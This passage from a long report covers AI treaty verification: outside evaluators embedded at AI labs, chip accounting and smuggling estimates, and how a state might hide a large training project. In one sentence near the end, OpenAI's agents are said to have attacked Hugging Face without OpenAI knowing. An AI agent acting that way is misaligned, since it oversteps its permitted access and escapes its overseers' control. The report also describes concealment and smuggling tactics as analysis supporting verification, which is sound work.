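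- METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse them during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

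This is much more than outsiders could see a year earlier, but less than an employee sees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask it to approve more names, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

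Critics who say OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access have the better case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access falls short of that. Staff often mention problems to colleagues before they write them in a report, so an evaluator who needs permission for conversations will miss some problems. But Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers of its findings should at least be able to tell whether it found nothing or could not look.

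It is also difficult to ensure that evaluators are independent. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds. That would remove one conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still decide which evaluators to admit and could decline to renew an arrangement it found uncomfortable.

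A rival state would gain little from any of this. Anthropic plans to show evaluators the compute and training details it will not publish, and to have them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. An American reader may trust METR to report honestly, but a Chinese official would have to rely on an American organisation, given access by an American company, for conclusions about evidence the official could not examine. Under New START, by contrast, Russian inspectors counted the warheads on American missiles themselves.

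## What can agencies learn by other means, without a rival's consent?

To learn more than AI companies and their evaluators publish, a rival government's intelligence agencies can count chips, follow electricity and money, read job advertisements and research papers, test released models, recruit insiders and break into networks. Most of these methods are much older than AI. Some work better against a commercial industry than against a weapons laboratory, because a company has to tell planning officials, investors and customers about its work.

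### What companies reveal in the course of business

In the United States, a company usually needs permits to build a data centre or run generators there, and outsiders can often read these permits. Analysts used such documents to find the water flow at Google's Omaha site and the permitted number of turbines at Colossus. Investors also want to know how much computing power they are paying for. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so outsiders struggle to work out its share of any one building, but it has disclosed its total capacity as about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

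Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the last figure to estimate that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI has to guess which chips these were, and assumes that OpenAI's mix matched what Nvidia was selling. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which a developer adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and a million older A100s, which need 1,000 watts each. H100s account for 60 per cent of the power needed by all the chips sold, so the developer probably added 40,000 H100s (60 megawatts) and 40,000 A100s (40 megawatts). The estimate for Google DeepMind is less certain, at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

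There is less public information about China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI computing as a lower bound, and they left China out of a chart of planned construction because they had too little information. A Chinese agency studying American AI therefore starts with a much better public record than an American agency studying Chinese AI.

### Counting chips

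Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that tracking chips will be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, especially if developers learn to spread one training run over many buildings. In chip accounting, an analyst estimates how many chips exist and subtracts those that have a known location or that their owners have scrapped:

missing = made − located − scrapped.

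Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses chip companies' revenue, typical prices, statements about shipments and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips have been made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds estimates of the memory and packaging that chip designers use. These provide a partial check on the chip estimates, since a designer cannot finish more chips than it has memory for.

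Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that count is uncertain by 3 per cent, 600,000 could be missing, three times as many as in Colossus. Under the 16-bit assumptions used earlier for Colossus, those 600,000 could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A Russian summary of Epoch AI's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 32 million by the middle of 2026, and 3 per cent of it would be almost a million.

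Even so, a 3 per cent margin would let an analyst rule out a secret project of the largest size, though not one several times the size of Colossus. The 600,000 missing chips would be only a quarter of the 2.5 million that the largest training run may soon use.

Public counts are much less precise than this. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for particular chips and periods, the high end is about twice the low end. Some errors cancel when analysts add the figures, but an error that affects every figure, such as a wrong price, does not. A government could get a more precise count by demanding sales records from chip companies on its own territory, but it would still have to find the chips. Suppose the records show 20 million made, give or take 1 per cent, and surveys locate 19.5 million, give or take 2 per cent. The best estimate is that 500,000 are missing. If the two errors are independent, they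 combine to √(200,000² + 390,000²) ≈ 440,000, so the true number could be from 60,000 to 940,000.

Chips also take time to deliver and install. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025. The other four million, equal to twenty Colossuses, were in transit or waiting to be installed. An analyst who compared chips sold with chips running on a single day would count them as missing.

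### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which created a market for smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's AI computing.

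Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it listed alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

Most of the alleged total comes from two cases. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of sending Nvidia hardware worth 2.5 billion dollars to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, but the indictment explicitly traces only 510 million dollars' worth to China. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while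 Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 at its sites. Chip accounting for this one company therefore leaves a gap of 50,000, which does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

Journalists have found many smaller dealers. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* summarises a Financial Times investigation of sales in 2025, which drew on documents and people familiar with the deals. Allen told a US House committee in written testimony that The Information had interviewed members of eight networks in 2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. He added that smugglers who were warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, which would have deceived an inspector who checked only the numbers.

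Grunewald and Fist (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called the data "patchy and likely unreliable" in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. If 140,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total depends on the share of smuggling that investigators found. It is 175,000 if they found 80 per cent, 560,000 if they found a quarter and 1.4 million if they found a tenth. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch.

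| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. The agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

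Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though goods passing through Malaysia or recorded under the wrong category could account for part of it. Chinese customs officers had little reason to hide the imports, because selling these chips is legal in China.

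### Chips made in China

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for a company secretly acting for Huawei. Heim estimates in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that these dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chip smuggling. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but it failed to identify the real customer, so even an exact production count would not have revealed where the dies went.

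American analysts have less to work with when the factory is also in China, because they cannot demand its records. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress expects China to have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, up from 4.6 million in 2026. American-designed chips would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, leaving roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents from other chips. A 20 per cent error in estimating that remainder would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, as large as a 3 per cent error in estimating the world's stock at the end of 2025.

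China's AI chip production is growing but still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chip accounting will lose much more of its value if China secures enough memory.

Some of China's computing power is also abroad. The Institute for Progress figures include about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 that Chinese users reach through foreign cloud services. Because the chips' location does not reveal who uses them, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that the United States require cloud companies to identify their customers.

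A companion study by ChinaTalk tried to check China's total by estimating how much computing the country's AI services need. It arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the 2.7 million from a separate count of chips. But the calculation assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. The study's own range runs from 10 per cent, which would imply 5.6 million chips for the same demand, to 30 per cent, which would imply 1.9 million. The match could easily be a coincidence, as the study's author acknowledges.

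### Electricity, purchases and money

Unlike satellite photographs, electricity readings would show how much power a data centre is using. A spy service might steal them from a grid operator or place its own sensors on the lines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think such readings could give a rough estimate of computing, but that coarse ones might reveal only large violations. The owner could keep the data centre's electricity off the public grid by building it inside a power station.

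Economists have long checked China's reported growth against its electricity use. Finding one concealed site from electricity data is harder, because an aluminium smelter may use many times as much power as a 50-megawatt data centre.

Procurement records can reveal specific purchases. In January 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese tender documents showed military bodies, state laboratories and universities buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. A government that wants secrecy can stop publishing tenders or buy through a private company, but the seller, the shipper and the installer will still know about the order.

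Bank records are another source of information. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments extend such rules to large purchases of AI hardware. Investigators already commonly use financial records against money laundering and sanctions evasion. These records are most useful when money crosses a border, because a state-owned bank can pay a domestic chip manufacturer without any foreign bank seeing the transaction. Shell companies can also hide the buyer.

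### Staff, papers and released models

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans, for instance if it starts to recruit engineers with experience of very large clusters of Huawei chips. Employees also take information with them when they leave. California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so know-how moves quickly between companies there, and some of it reaches foreign governments. But an advertisement may describe a project that never goes ahead, and a former employee's knowledge is soon out of date.

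Research papers often name the hardware used to produce their results. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts AI papers by the chips they used, including Nvidia's, Google's and Huawei's, which could help an analyst see whether researchers are changing suppliers. Analysts can also learn from a sudden lack of papers. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and took it as a sign that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today, because many AI companies already publish little about how they train their models.

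Tests of released models give the most direct evidence of what a developer can do. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so a foreign agency can run the models on its own computers without the developer knowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

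Such a test sets only a minimum, because the developer may have a better unreleased model. It may also overstate a model's general ability if the developer trained it on very similar questions, and it cannot show where the ability came from. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress analysis of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. According to that analysis, the American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of it through distillation. An agency cannot learn from tests alone how fast those developers would advance without American models to copy.

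### Informants, intercepts and intrusions

An insider can explain what a project is for, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Many are uneasy about their own work, and someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity may care little which country wins the race. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs foreign sources), suggests telling such people that only the United States can be relied on to develop AI carefully, though a researcher who has followed the incidents of 2026 might not believe this.

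Recruiting sources has become harder and riskier. Cameras and face recognition can record a case officer's movements for months, and AI can search the recordings for meetings. Mulligan also warns that a fraudster can use a language model to invent plausible secrets and support them with forged documents and photographs. Officers who do not understand the technical terms may struggle to spot the fakes.

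AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that American agencies will find this work harder than Chinese agencies will, because China watches its citizens more closely and leading American AI companies have had weak security. One case suggests how much an insider can take. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, including details of the company's AI chips and data centres, while secretly working with Chinese companies.

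Intercepted messages and stolen files can reveal things that outside measurements cannot, such as a planned training run or the test results of an unreleased model. In early 2023, a hacker read discussions in an OpenAI staff forum and stole details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. The public did not know about the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, who would have far fewer resources than a state agency.

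Governments have practised cyber-espionage for decades, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works against AI companies, because a successful operation stays secret. A target can encrypt its messages, keep important computers off the internet or plant false information. The access needed to monitor a company would also let an intruder steal its model, so the company has strong reasons to block even an intruder who only wants to monitor.

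### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering and rivalled the best American models. A week later Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss for a company in American history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

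Much of the story was already public. DeepSeek had offered a preview of R1 two months earlier, on 20 November 2024, and claimed results close to those of OpenAI's first reasoning model. In late December it published V3, the model it built R1 from, with a detailed technical report. According to that report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to satisfy the first American export rules. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about 5.6 million dollars at an assumed rental price. The famous claim that R1 cost 6 million dollars comes from this figure, which leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

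Analysts could check whether the claim was plausible. Training takes roughly six operations for each number the model uses on each token. V3 uses 37 billion numbers at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips with a top 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second could do at most about 10²⁵ operations in 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek would have needed about a third of that, which is believable. Anyone could confirm the model's size by downloading it, but they had to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens. Satellites would have helped little, because 2,048 chips at 1,500 watts each need only about 3 megawatts.

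AI Frontiers quotes the security publication The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief took this to suggest that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That is possible, but the officials' surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew, because an analyst may have written a warning that nobody read. Such reports would normally be secret.

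The surprise probably came mainly from inattention rather than poor collection, since DeepSeek had published the most important facts itself. Some analysis was also missing, because someone had to connect an efficient base model with the promising preview and work out what the combination could do. Better collection would have helped establish facts missing from the papers, such as how many chips DeepSeek owned in total and how much its earlier experiments had cost.

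Later in 2025, Heim called Chinese advances of this kind predictable. He attributed DeepSeek's rise partly to the 2022 export rules, which had let Nvidia sell the H800. That explanation was easier to give after R1 was released, but it relies on information that was public in 2024.

### What governments have changed since

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. They were to work with the Department of Energy, White House staff and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce. The plan also called for Commerce and intelligence officials to work more closely on the diversion of chips. It did not say what new staff or money the agencies would get for these tasks, and most of the results would be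 secret.

The public results have come mainly from testing. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models that found they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI's parent department also promotes American technology abroad, so readers elsewhere may want independent tests before they accept the ranking. According to Heffernan, a later joint US–UK assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

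New rules may also help agencies account for chips. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, on the condition that Chinese buyers adopt procedures to comply with export rules. Unlike smuggling, a licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer. That record shows who first received the chips, but officials would need later checks to learn whether the chips had moved.

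Human intelligence may have changed less. In March 2026, Mulligan still said the CIA's system for telling case officers what to look for was insufficient for AI. He argues that an officer who has not received a specific request may hear something important about chip manufacturing or a loss-of-control incident and not report it. He wants every case officer to receive basic AI training and regularly updated lists of questions. Mulligan left the CIA in 2014 and makes few claims about its present operations, so the agency may already have done some of this.

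## Could a large AI project be hidden altogether?

A government that wanted to keep a large AI project secret would have to hide it from satellites, chip counters, informants and hackers for as long as it lasted. Its chances would depend partly on whether it built an undeclared data centre, ran the project inside one that outsiders already knew about, or spread the work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues distinguish unaccounted-for work at known data centres from hidden sites and scattered collections of chips, because monitors need different evidence to rule them out.

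### How large would the project have to be?

A small project is easier to hide than a large one, so the difficulty of hiding a violation depends largely on how much computing it requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four set an outright limit on the size of a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the 16-bit assumptions used earlier for Colossus, one H100 chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A violator could break the strictest limit in that time with about 320 chips and half a megawatt. Breaking the loosest would take about 320,000 chips and 480 megawatts, which is more than Colossus has.

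The table shows how a site's chance of being noticed varies with its size. The last two columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the training run figures use the same assumptions as above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | 90-day training run | If the owner hides nothing | If the owner hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Satellites find it reliably | Difficult to hide, but monitors cannot rule it out |
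| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly detectable | Monitors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | Satellites are of little use |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Fits in a 12-metre container | Satellites are of little use |

The 1,000-chip row is more worrying than it looks, because a site of that size could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about three months.

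The claim that satellites can find sites of 10 megawatts rests on a single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Nobody had deliberately hidden these sites, and four is a very small number. The Federation of American Scientists more cautiously limited its own method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An intelligence agency may do better than either method but would not disclose it.

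### An undeclared site

A project at the frontier would be well above these sizes. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a Washington think tank, put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips and expected them to grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. Epoch AI's projection of 2.5 million H100-equivalents is higher still. Even 100,000 would need 150 to 200 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

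Someone has to supply that electricity and carry the heat away. Builders have to work on the site for many months, and the Abilene project needs a few thousand of them for about two years. The chips have to come from one of a handful of manufacturers. A secret project might avoid one of these traces, but it would have to avoid all of them, because a rival needs only one good lead to find it.

A hidden site would continue to leave traces after construction, because large clusters of chips break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip run would have about 47 a day. Software can handle some of these, but technicians have to replace failed parts and reseat cables by hand. The site would therefore need a permanent skilled staff and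 regular deliveries of spare parts.

However, an agency can photograph a building without recognising its purpose, as happened at Tarmiya in Iraq. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, an ordinary industrial building is the easiest place to hide a data centre, because neither its deliveries nor its staff would attract attention. If a site were completed before an agreement began, most traces of its construction would also have appeared before monitors had a list of suspect sites. Monitors could still search archived pictures, but only if they knew roughly where to look.

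Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI's records trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Working from these records, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million missing. This limit is high, since a million H100-equivalents would fill Colossus five times. It also depends on all the missing chips being in one place, but many probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked.

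The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has published one of the few numerical estimates of how much AI computing a state could hide. The estimate is for a hypothetical deal to slow AI development, called Plan A. According to a reader's comment quoting the estimate under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80 per cent confidence interval and assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently.

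The range works out to between 32,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 32 million that existed in mid-2026. The lower figure is a sixth the size of Colossus and the upper one is more than twice its size. The same comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but someone who is apparently a member of the project replied that this figure does not yet account for detection. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate is best read as an informed guess, since nobody has a record of past covert AI projects to test it against.

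Both arguments are sound, but they apply to projects of different sizes. A secret site with 2.5 million chips would need more than a gigawatt and would be very hard to miss. A site with 50,000 chips might stay hidden for years, especially in a country that already has thousands of factories that use similar amounts of power and cooling. How much that matters depends on what 50,000 chips can do, which keeps increasing as algorithms improve.

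### Underground and under the sea

Putting a data centre underground hides the features that analysts use to identify one, such as the shape of the hall and the layout of its foundations, but the builders still have to dig. Clymer's work suggests that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres, so 100,000 might need 20,000 square metres. A cavern of that area with an eight-metre ceiling has a volume of 160,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so the builders would have to remove about 240,000 cubic metres. That is 16,000 lorry loads of 15 cubic metres each, or about 44 a day for a year.

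A satellite could easily photograph the lorries and the growing heap of rock at an underground construction site, but a mine, a railway tunnel or an army bunker produces the same kind of heap. Building underground therefore hides a site's purpose better than its existence, as it did with the tunnels at Fordow in Iran.

Heat could also reveal a concealed data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. But they acknowledge that an owner might release the heat into a large body of water, and the evidence suggests that satellites could miss it there. Researchers have used satellites to track warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear power station, but that station was rated at about 5,900 megawatts and released its water at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI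 Treaty Verification?* calculates that the heat from a 150- to 200-megawatt data centre on the seabed would usually be indistinguishable from natural variation in the sea's temperature.

According to the same work, underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of a seabed data centre to pick up the sound of its transformers. That generally means inside the host country's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometres from the coast. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a recording alone would do little to identify the source.

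A seabed data centre would be much easier to detect during construction than afterwards. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a power cable of the necessary size. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can look for ships that have switched theirs off. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building large sealed hulls for computers. Ships would also have to return to the site for repairs throughout a training run. The largest underwater data centre now operating, off Shanghai, uses 2.3 megawatts and is only partly submerged. A state that wanted to keep a data centre secret would almost certainly build it on land.

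### A military complex near Beijing

China is building what appears to be a military command centre about 20 miles south-west of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* describes a 1,500-acre site, ten times the size of the Pentagon, that military experts expect to replace the army's headquarters in the Western Hills. The description is based on satellite images cited in the press.

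Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the site might also conceal a huge AI data centre. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Webster, an Atlantic Council senior fellow writing in a personal capacity, points to signs of underground construction, a nearby lake that could provide cooling, and a military purpose that would explain the heavy security. He also says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review.

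This is speculation, and one of its supporting comparisons is misleading. Webster calls the complex far bigger than the "~92 acre campus" that Meta plans in Louisiana, but 92 acres (about four million square feet) is the floor area of Meta's planned buildings. The site Meta announced covers some 2,250 acres, so the Chinese site is smaller.

The larger difficulty is that a command centre would look much the same with or without a data centre beneath it, because commanders who expect to work through a nuclear war also want tunnels, guards, generators and cooling. Suppose an analyst gives Webster's idea a 2 per cent chance before seeing any pictures. If tunnels and a lake are equally likely under both explanations, seeing them leaves the chance at 2 per cent. A new substation of several hundred megawatts would be more informative, because a headquarters has little use for that much power. If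 one were ten times as likely with a data centre as without, the chance would rise to about 17 per cent. That would justify a closer look, but analysts would still need a purchase record, an intercepted message or someone who had worked inside to confirm it.

Webster adds that a Chinese government committed to such a program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but American analysts reasoned the same way about Iraq and reached the wrong conclusion.

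### Secret work inside a known site

A secret project needs no new building if it can use a commercial data centre that is already running. The centre's owner already has a reason to use hundreds of megawatts, buy chips and employ guards. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 would use only about 1 per cent of the power at a 300-megawatt site. A larger project could use a fifth of the site's 200,000 chips to complete a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If those chips would otherwise have been serving customers, the site's total electricity use might hardly change. Satellites, customs records and chip counts are almost useless for detecting such a project, because every chip is where its owner says it is.

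People are more likely to reveal the project. Someone has to take 40,000 chips away from paying customers or from other research teams, and those teams will ask why. Engineers have to keep the run going, managers account for its cost, and security staff keep colleagues away. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of revealing it to a foreign agency. The chance that at least one person does so in a year is then 39 per cent if 500 people know (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and 5 per cent if 50 do.

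These figures are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on the country. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Biopreparat's secret lasted for years despite its huge staff, many of whom may not have known what the work was for. An AI company whose engineers change jobs every few years would find it much harder to keep such a secret. But most of a project's staff, such as those who maintain servers or supply power, do not have to know what the software is doing. Even OpenAI did not know in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

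No one appears to have published an estimate of how likely a project of this kind is to be detected. A foreign government would be unwise to assume that detection is likely. Without a well-placed source, it may not learn of the project until the model is put to use, and it may not recognise the model even then.

### Work spread over many small sites

Chips in a training run normally sit close together because, after each step, every group of chips has to send the others the adjustments it has calculated for the model's numbers. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes. One full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips would be idle 94 per cent of the time.

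Researchers have reduced this problem by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the sites in the example exchanged results once every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, losing only 3 per cent of their time. Google DeepMind has since cut the bandwidth needed for one such method, DiLoCo, by a factor of about 100 while producing models of similar quality, but it tested this only on models far smaller than frontier ones. The copies diverge between exchanges, so a dispersed run may need extra steps to reach the same result.

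The runs that developers have actually carried out this way are small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion numbers, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s at a time, spread over three continents. The chips spent about 83 per cent of their time computing, compared with 96 per cent when all of them were in the United States. In March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B described theirs as the largest collaborative, globally distributed run so far, with 72 billion numbers and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per number per token, that is

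6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

A single 300-megawatt site could do about 1,300 times as much in 90 days.

Large companies have divided much bigger runs among a few large data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its most powerful model, at several data centres linked by its own fast network. A frontier run therefore need not happen in one building, but this example is much weaker evidence that a run could be hidden, because each of Google's data centres is large enough for satellites to find and few other organisations have such a network.

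Scher and Thiergart worry about an intermediate case, in which sites with around 5,000 chips each contribute to a large run. A run with 100,000 chips would need 20 such sites, each using about 7.5 megawatts. Each would be smaller than the sites on which Clymer's program worked, and together they would be a tiny fraction of the world's data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to "significant levels of AI compute".

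Dispersal also gives the project more ways to fail. It needs 20 buildings, 20 groups of technicians and 20 sets of deliveries, and the sites must keep exchanging data. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. At 1 per cent per site, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A run on 2.5 million chips would need 500 such sites, and even at 1 per cent per site, the chance that at least one is exposed would be 99 per cent.

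Finding one site doesn't necessarily reveal the project. An agency that finds 5,000 chips in an office park has found a twentieth of the computing power, and the owner may say that the chips serve local businesses. To prove otherwise, the agency would have to show that the chips were exchanging training results with the other 19 sites. For now, the best reason to doubt that a frontier project could hide in this way is that the training runs completed over ordinary connections have been small. But those runs were the work of volunteers and small companies, and a state could afford better connections and far more chips.

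### Adding up weak sources

Wasil and colleagues compare a good monitoring system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers some of the holes in the others. Suppose an agency has five sources, perhaps satellites, chip counts, electricity data, bank records and informants, and each has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a secret project in a year. If the sources are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 67 per cent.

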